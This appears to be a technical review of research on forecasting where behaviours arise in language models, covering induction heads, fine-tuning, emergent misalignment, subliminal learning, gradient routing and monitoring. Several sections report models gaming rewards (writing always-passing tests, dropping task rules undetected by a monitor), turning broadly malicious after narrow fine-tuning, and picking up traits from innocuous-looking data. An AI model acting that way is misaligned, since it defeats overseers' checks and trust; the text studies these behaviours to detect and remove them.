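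Xu's measurements of Pythia 1B after a single training step are the closest thing to a test, and they showed no sign of the future induction head. But selectivity and the participation ratio both describe activity, and Wang's 2026 theorem shows that ReLU neurons with identical activity can differ in weights that determine which of them will learn the behaviour. Xu also compared induction selectivity with simple statistics of each head's output weights and found at most a weak relationship. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention* identified induction heads in trained models from other properties of their weights. A useful formula based on initial weights may exist, but researchers would need to know which properties to examine.

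Xu had only one training run of each model, so could not separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order, or estimate how often the same kind of head would succeed. Xu expects the particular heads that join or drop out to differ between runs. The ten heads with an early rise in participation ratio are also a selected group, because Xu chose them after they had become induction heads. To test whether the rise can predict this, researchers would have to count how many of all the heads with a high ratio at 0.5 billion tokens later became induction heads, over several seeds.

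## Behaviours added by fine-tuning a trained model

Many safety-relevant behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, take shape after pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on example conversations, or use reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. This training starts from learned weights rather than random ones. Swapping two heads with all their connections still leaves the output unchanged, but the heads now differ, and one may be an induction head while its neighbour is an attention sink. A forecaster can run the model to find out what each unit does, then try to predict which existing parts the new training will use.

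Fine-tuned versions of one model are also easier to compare. They start from the same base model (the model before fine-tuning), so a head number initially refers to the same head in each. And fine-tuning is usually less sensitive to small disturbances than training from random weights, as Kwok and colleagues found.

### Old parts in new behaviours

Entity tracking provides one of the clearer cases of reuse. In this task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) located the heads that Llama-7B uses for this task. They replaced signals between heads with signals from a scrambled version of the task, and kept the heads for which the replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 of the model's 1,024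 heads remained.

They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. One of the three was fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, all heads | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
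| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads got almost every answer wrong. A list made from the base model alone would have named heads that can reproduce 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but it would have missed many others. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in the two arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so the early list covers at most 41% of each circuit. Llama-7B could already do the task before fine-tuning, which makes this an easier case than predicting where a model will learn a new behaviour.

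Backtracking is closer to a new behaviour. Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution, write "Wait", and try something else. Ward, Lin and colleagues compared one such model with its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025). They ran both models on the same 300 solutions written by the reasoning model and recorded the activity in layer 10. For each model, they took the average activity shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the solutions, which gave a direction. They then added these directions to the models' activity while the models wrote, a technique called steering.

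The direction from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response.

Ward and colleagues still identified the direction in hindsight, because they needed the reasoning model's solutions to find it. The signal was also often present when the model did not backtrack, so it can be only part of the cause. They tested only one reasoning model.

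### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning barely changes most of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. After ordinary fine-tuning on written examples, only 6 to 15% of weights were unchanged.

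To see whether fine-tuning changes the same weights each time, researchers fine-tuned a model of 8 billion weights twice with different seeds. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected by chance. That is 38% of the way from chance to complete agreement. The overlap also exceeded chance when the runs used different training data, or when they differed in seed, data and algorithm together.

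Rounding may explain part of this overlap. These models store weights with only two or three significant digits, and near 0.01 the possible values are about 0.00006 apart. Rounding can erase a smaller change to such a weight, whatever the seed. If this effect is large, we can predict from the sizes of the starting weights which ones will probably stay the same, but not what the others will learn to do.

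Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time. This produced nearly the same model as the first run, with every weight within 0.0001. A lottery ticket only has to match the full network's accuracy, so this result is stronger, but the mask again comes from a finished run. The changed weights were also spread fairly evenly over all the layers, so the mask doesn't identify a particular place in the network.

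The small number of weight changes seems to depend more on the data than on reinforcement learning itself. Fine-tuning a model on good answers it had written itself left about 91% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It is hard to forecast because the only fault in the training data is the insecure code.

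Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked inside the model for the cause of emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers from a single field such as health, law or car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice recommended robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

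Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to separate the activity in GPT-4o's middle layer into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ranked the features by how much their activity on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. Ten features stood out for the misbehaviour they caused. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned fine-tuned models behave better.

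One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character. When the model is then fine-tuned on bad car advice, strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes that advice more likely. It also makes the character's other behaviour more likely.

Wang and colleagues found the feature by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so they did not predict its role. But it can now serve as a warning sign in later models. In mixtures of good and bad data, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad. Scores on the misbehaviour tests were still zero at that point, and became positive only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This is early detection rather than prediction, because the researchers had to fine-tune a model on each mixture before measuring the feature.

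In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four other models, all open-weight. They raised misalignment to as much as 62% by steering with single features. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Models can react differently even though such features exist. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets and finds large differences in susceptibility, with no clear relation to size. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour sometimes misbehaved in different ways. The study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

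### Predicting a direction is not predicting a head

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned misaligned models contain similar directions for misalignment, and that a direction from one model can suppress misbehaviour in another. A forecaster who knows the direction from earlier models can therefore look for it in the next one. But many heads and neurons can contribute to the same direction, so knowing the direction does not identify which of them will produce it.

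Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for those heads. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They then copied the output of each of the 368 candidate heads in the earlier layers, one at a time, from each fine-tuned model into the base model, and measured how far this moved the activity in layer 23 towards the misalignment direction.

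Three heads were among the top five in all three models: heads 1 and 4 of layer 21 and head 3 of layer 18. If the rankings were unrelated, the expected number of such heads would be about 0.001. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with the base model's output reduced misbehaviour considerably:

| Training data | Unaltered model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
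| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

These figures come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but they suggest a way to predict which individual heads will matter. The medical and financial models share three of their top five heads, and predicting that all three would also be in the sports model's top five would have been correct. A random head would have had a 1.4% chance of being in that top five.

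Haseeb and Tahir did not make this forecast in advance, and all three runs used the same seed, so their LoRA additions may have started with the same random values. Heads close to layer 23 may also rank highly whatever the model learns, because their output reaches that layer almost directly. A head's output can also change because earlier layers send it different information, even if its own weights stay the same. The method therefore finds heads that carry the misbehaviour, which may not be the heads that fine-tuning changed.

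Misbehaviour can also arise from changes in quite different places. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one subject and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others. For each pair of subjects, the two rates fitted

Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. With α = −1 and β = 0.5, for example, a rise from 50% to 84% in the training subject goes with a rise from 16% to 31% in the other.

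When the researchers trained all layers, much the same line fitted all five models, relating misbehaviour in one subject to misbehaviour in another. A line fitted to four of the models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth. But the forecast is based on misbehaviour the model shows after fine-tuning, so it can't be made beforehand.

They also trained only three neighbouring layers at a time. Models could learn the unsafe behaviour in early or late layers, but it spread less to other subjects from late layers. For medical and do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 for the bottom three layers and 0.37 for the top three. Steering one of the models worked best in the middle layers, so the layer where a direction has the most influence is a poor guide to which layers training has to change.

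### Scoring training data before fine-tuning

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, in work for Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait, then to avoid it, and subtract the average activity during the second set of answers from the average during the first.

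Because this method needs only a description of the trait, researchers can find the direction before any fine-tuning. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted four persona vectors from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the one for humour stayed weak. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could still steer the finished chat model. The vectors may form even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

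The method doesn't work for every trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that when it failed, researchers could sometimes recover the missing direction from a related fine-tuned model.

Chen's group also used persona vectors to score training data. If v is the vector, x a prompt, y the answer in the data and y′ the answer that the model would give now, the score is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)],

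where a is the model's average activity over an answer. Suppose the answer in the data reaches 2.1 along the vector and the model's own answer reaches 0.4. The score is then 1.7, which suggests that training on this example will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because an example that resembles what the model already writes will hardly change it.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this score independently in *Concept Influence*. They built four datasets in which half the examples were faulty, removed the examples with the highest scores, and fine-tuned two models on the rest. The score worked well when the faulty data were closely related to the behaviour being tested, as with bad medical advice and malicious opinions. It was less reliable when the relation was more distant, as with mistakes in school mathematics. Influence functions, which use gradients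 to estimate each example's effect on the trained model, worked better on such distant data, but they took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 142 seconds for the score.

This test measures how well the score ranks the examples in a dataset, but not how accurately it predicts the size of the resulting change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method for preference data, which finds the concepts that best separate preferred from rejected answers and treats them as guesses about what the model will learn. The paper then checks these by training the model.

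A forecaster can also make predictions without using the model's internal activity. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. Their best system uses a language model to read the data and rate how strongly and broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. The system combines these ratings with how often that kind of misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments and how often the model already shows it.

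For models and datasets it had not seen, the system achieved an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that it would rank a case where misbehaviour increased above one where it did not 80% of the time. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, where 0.5 is chance. The choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model, and the model's existing rate of misbehaviour did not predict the outcome on its own. The outcomes came from multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may be less accurate for misbehaviour in real conversations.

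### Learning a trait from unrelated numbers

Reading the data would not help if the data contained no sign of the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described such a case in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining 10,000 answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

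Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of this movement with Δ is

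Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, even if the input has nothing to do with cats. If Δ was a gradient step towards a preference for cats, the student's step will, to a first approximation, either strengthen its own preference for cats or leave it unchanged.

This forecast is made before the student's training, but it concerns the weights as a whole, so individual heads could still move in the opposite direction. Because of permutation symmetry, shuffling the student's heads beforehand would not affect the transfer.

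The effect is less dependable in practice than the inequality may suggest. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA addition, which limits how many independent directions the weight changes can use. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Both effects disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

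The effect also depended on the prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in at most 13% when tested without a system prompt. After training, the researchers found that they could recover most of the effect by switching on the trained additions only in the feed-forward parts of the first half of the layers, and only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt.

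*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* presents evidence against the claim that the effect requires LoRA. The effect also appeared in Pythia 160M when the researchers trained all the weights with ordinary gradient descent. They then varied how much the teacher and student had in common. The table gives the number of runs in which the student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control student did.

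| Pythia teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models that started from different weights, though usually much more weakly. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives one way for a trait to transfer but does not exclude others. For example, number lists that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia models.

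The theorem covers only pairs that are identical when fine-tuning begins, as in the top row. The models in the second row started pretraining with the same random weights, but trained for 143,000 steps on differently ordered data, so their weights differed by the time fine-tuning began. Their larger gains suggest that the random initial weights still influenced how the finished models were organized, possibly because heads with the same initial weights tended to take on similar roles.

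A second family of models did not show this pattern. Among OLMo models with about a billion weights, 37% of runs beat every control when the two models in a pair had the same initial weights but different pretraining text, compared with 48% when they had the same text but different initial weights.

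## Choosing the location in advance, and watching for it

Developers who cannot predict which units will learn a behaviour may be able to choose them instead. Any group of sibling units could learn the behaviour, so developers can pick a group arbitrarily and control which training examples change its weights.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a way to do this:

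1. Set aside a region of the network, for example some extra neurons in several layers.
2. Label training examples that teach the behaviour.
3. Run every example through the whole network as usual.
4. For labelled examples, set the gradients outside the region to zero, so that only the region learns from them. Let other examples update the network normally.
5. After training, delete the region to remove the behaviour, or keep it and monitor its activity.

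### A network with two regions

Suppose a network has a region A for general use and a region B for the target behaviour. It trains on ordinary examples and target examples. Each kind of example has its own two adjustable numbers, one in A and one in B, and the output is their sum. The right output is always 1, and all four numbers start at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let ordinary examples update only A when routing is on.

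| Training method | Kind of example | A | B | Output after deleting B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without routing | Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without routing | Target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With routing | Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| With routing | Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without routing, both regions learn half of everything, so deleting B damages both abilities equally. With routing, deleting B removes only the target behaviour.

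Now suppose the developers find and label only half of the target examples. The unlabelled half updates both regions. B learns from all the target examples and A from half of them, so B ends at 2/3 and A at 1/3. Deleting B leaves an output of 1/3. If the developers had thrown away the labelled examples instead, the unlabelled half would have taught the network the whole behaviour, and the output would be 1.

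The gap widens if each region multiplies an incoming weight by an outgoing one, as a neuron does. Suppose all these weights start at 0.01 and grow in proportion to their own size, with B's growing at twice the rate of A's. When the output reaches 1, B's weights have grown about 100-fold and A's only about 10-fold, so B contributes 0.99 and A 0.01. The labels made B learn faster, and B removed the error before A could learn much from it.

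Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that labelled examples create useful features in the region, and that these features also respond to related unlabelled examples, leaving the rest of the network little to learn. In a language model of 303 million weights, they routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activity that passes between layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included Oregon, Colorado and Texas, which they had not routed.

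### Incomplete labels

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included Anthropic researchers, measured how much a network learns outside its reserved region. The team used a variant called selective gradient masking, which also switches the region off while the network processes examples confidently labelled as ordinary, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

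They trained models of up to 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved a region for Spanish. In the largest model, the region was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled, amounting to 144 million tokens in one run. After they deleted the region, that model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so 0.7% had leaked. Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was higher in smaller models. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

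Shilov and colleagues also found direct signs of absorption. When they gave a trained model Spanish text without masking any gradients, the weights in the Spanish region changed the most relative to their size. But the general weights received only slightly weaker updates from Spanish than from English, so the size of the updates does not fully explain the low leakage.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended the idea to several removable regions at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They trained models with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. To measure what remained after removing a module, they calculated what fraction of a full ordinary training run would give the same loss on that subject. With half the training data labelled, this was 60% for their method and 85% for data filtering. Even a model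 that never saw the subject would score above zero, because general language skills help it predict any text.

With complete labels, routing had less of an advantage. Training a general model first and then adding a small LoRA module for each subject worked about as well in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. But routed modules combined better. Switching on all four preserved performance on each subject, even though the model had never trained with all four on, while combining LoRA modules made performance worse.

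### Side effects and relearning

Reserving a region usually reduces a model's general ability somewhat. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to a small region. The model's loss on general topics was as high as if it had been trained with 5% less computation. In the bilingual experiment with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model's loss on English matched that of a filtered model that had completed only 80% of its training.

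Other versions harmed the model more. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tested one in which repeated passages could change only one group of neurons and all other text only another group. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed any neurons, and removing the first group became more harmful as training went on. The strict division may have been part of the problem, since Shilov and colleagues let most of their data update both regions.

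Cloud and colleagues also had to repair a model after deletion to make the removal selective. They routed 20 words related to virology to a region of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting that region raised the loss by 1.94 on general text and 1.69 on biological text. After 32 steps of training on general text and a short attempt to reteach biology from two documents, the increases were 0.03 on general text and 0.18 on biological text.

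Relearning is a harder test of whether the knowledge is gone. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until their loss on biology text matched an ordinary model's. The routed model needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science. A model that had been trained on biology and then put through a standard unlearning procedure needed 50. All of these tests used loss on text as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, which models this small do not have.

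### Routing with an unreliable monitor

Labels are especially unreliable when a model learns to cheat, because it may do so in ways its developers cannot detect. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested routing on this problem in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added two sets of neurons to every layer of a trained model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Answers that a monitor flagged as cheating updated only one set, while other answers updated both. After training, they deleted the set that had learned from the flagged answers.

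In one task, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit a program along with a test for it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by dropping the rule against reusing numbers, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

When Ward and colleagues penalized flagged answers, the model stopped writing such tests but dropped the rule in about 26% of its answers. With routing, it cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of its answers during training. After they deleted the reserved neurons, it hardly cheated in any way. It also solved 16 percentage points more problems than the original model on a version where cheating was impossible. When they trained the model without routing and then deleted neurons, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

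This success does not depend on absorption. The detectable way of cheating already earned the full reward, so training did not push the model to find the others. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory experiments gradient sizes did not clearly separate the two sets of neurons. They also deliberately chose tasks where penalties fail, so the results do not show how often penalties fail in practice.

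A version of the experiment used Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions cheated, and a fifth of those were labelled as cheating. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Each method had only one training run. Without that prompt, most methods kept cheating below about 5%, so the test gave little basis for comparing them.

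### The data must be recognizable

Absorption reduces the number of examples developers need to label, but they still have to recognize some of the data that produces the behaviour. A person reading the number lists that pass on a preference for cats, for example, would not know to route them. Induction poses a different problem, because almost any long text repeats words, so routing everything that teaches induction would mean routing nearly all the data.

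Even with good labels, a harmful ability may overlap with a useful one. Much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines would also help someone make a biological weapon. If both abilities rely on the same features, no choice of region can separate them completely. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation would survive later fine-tuning, which developers might do without routing.

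### Giving each neuron a fixed identity

Another approach is to make the units unequal, so that the same unit tends to take the same role in every training run. Developers could then train one network, find out what each unit does, and use that to predict what the units in the next network will do. They would not need to label any data.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, did this by fixing some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values. Each neuron has its own pattern of fixed weights, and every run uses the same ones. Exchanging the trainable weights of two neurons changes the network's output, because the fixed weights stay in place. The fixed values have to be large to have much effect. In one network they were typically around 1, while the trainable weights started at about 0.03.

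The table shows the loss barrier at the midpoint between two separately trained networks. Only the middle column gives the barrier after matching the networks' units, using the method of Ainsworth and colleagues.

| Network and data | Standard networks | Standard networks, matched | Networks with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
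| Graph network, scientific papers | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights worked better than matching the units afterwards. Changing the activation function to treat each neuron differently helped less, and fixing only the biases (constants added to each neuron's input) did not help.

Fixing weights in advance sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. Lim and colleagues trained 10,000 small standard ResNets and 10,000 with fixed weights, using varied settings. The standard networks averaged 73.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and those with fixed weights averaged 64.0%, though the networks with fixed weights also had 22% fewer trainable weights. In the graph network, accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.1%. Training could also take much longer. The network with the most extreme fixed weights needed 72 passes through the data to reach 70% accuracy on its training images, compared with 11 for a standard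 ResNet.

These experiments measured barriers, which can be low even when units in the same position do different jobs. Bürgin and colleagues analysed when a neuron should actually keep the same feature across runs. Their explanation depends on how large the trainable weights have to be. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights are the sum of a fixed part and a trainable part. Neuron 1 has the fixed part (3, 0) and neuron 2 has (0, 3). The network needs one feature with total weights (2, 1) and another with (1, 2):

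- If neuron 1 takes the first feature and neuron 2 the second, the trainable parts are (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 4.
- If they take the opposite features, the trainable parts are (−2, 2) and (2, −2), which add up to 16.

Weight decay favours small trainable weights, so it favours the first arrangement in every run. But if the two inputs always had the same value, only the sum of a neuron's weights would matter. Both fixed parts add up to 3, so the two neurons would need trainable weights of the same size to learn any given feature, and nothing would favour either arrangement. A network can therefore lose its exact symmetry while its neurons remain interchangeable on its training data.

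Developers might also give chosen units an advantage by changing their initial scale, as Wang did with one of eight neurons. In larger image networks, Kunin's and Jarvis's groups rescaled only whole layers. In a network with many features to learn, a fast neuron might learn whichever feature comes first, in which case scale alone would determine which neuron learns early but not what it learns.

### Three ways to monitor a behaviour

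If developers have not assigned a behaviour to a location, they can monitor a fixed list of units chosen early in training, screen all units repeatedly, or use measures that don't depend on location. Induction heads are a useful test of these policies because the set of heads that perform induction changes during training.

A fixed list does badly because heads can gain or lose a role during training. In Pythia 1B, an early list of five induction heads would have included three that later lost the role and missed one that later gained it. A fixed list also saves little work, because researchers have to run text through most of the model to measure the attention of five heads, and the same run can provide measurements for all 128.

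Xu's screen of every head uses about half a million tokens per checkpoint. Applying it to all 154 published checkpoints of Pythia 1B would take about 79 million tokens, less than 0.03% of the number used in training. Repeated screening therefore takes little compute for a role with a simple test, and it detects turnover if the checkpoints are close enough together.

When screening heads, Xu had to use more precise arithmetic for Pythia's early checkpoints because some attention values were too small for the usual 16-bit numbers. Xu also kept every head that scored above the induction cutoff, even if its attention-sink score was higher.

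Screening still misses heads that contribute without showing the expected pattern, such as the OLMoE head that found the earlier A. It also requires a test of whether a head plays the role in question. Such a test exists for induction because the correct target is a known position in the text, but nobody can specify in advance which word a head should attend to when a model is planning to deceive someone.

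Behavioural tests avoid this problem and are unaffected by turnover, because they measure only what the model does. They can take a lot of computation. To test Qwen3-32B for cheating, Ward and colleagues gave it 99 tasks of up to 64 turns each and had another language model check the results. Behavioural tests also miss whatever their designers fail to anticipate. The model that dropped the rule against reusing numbers would have looked honest to anyone relying on the monitor from its training. A weak ability can also be hard to detect, since even finished models with strong induction heads got few answers right on Xu's sequences.

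Researchers can instead monitor a direction in the model's activity, such as a persona vector. Once they have the direction, this takes only one extra calculation per token. It matters little if new attention heads replace the old ones, as long as they write to the same direction. However, the direction can shift during training, so researchers may need to extract it again, and they can only monitor traits whose directions they have found.

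A region created by gradient routing combines some of these advantages. It works like a fixed list of units, except that training keeps directing the labelled behaviour to them. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring such a region to detect when a model uses a particular ability. Monitoring it would miss any part of the ability learned outside the region.

### When an early location is still useful

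A short list of units saves work when each unit needs its own test. For example, disabling all 128 heads of Pythia 1B one at a time would take about 66 million tokens per checkpoint, compared with 2.6 million for five heads. Over all 154 checkpoints, the totals would be 10 billion and 0.4 billion tokens. Researchers could use an early list to decide which heads to study closely, and update it with the screen that takes less compute.

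A forecast of timing is more useful than a forecast of location for deciding when to save checkpoints. In Xu's main series, the entire rise of Pythia's best induction head fell between two neighbouring checkpoints, and extra checkpoints in that interval would have shown how it happened. The right schedule depends on the role a head learns. In OLMo, the induction circuit had formed by 23 billion tokens, long before most heads became attention sinks. Saving frequent checkpoints only in the first 1% of training would have covered the formation of the induction circuit but missed the change to attention sinks.

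The main objection to early lists is that many functions do not stay in a few units, but how much this matters depends on the role. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports that each of three finished models, with 124 to 410 million weights, had exactly one head with an extreme preference for the previous token. In the largest model, that head gave the previous token about 24,000 times the baseline level of attention. A one-entry list would have covered the most specialized head for this role. Induction in the same model was spread over more heads, each with a weaker preference, so a short list of the strongest heads would have missed much of the function.
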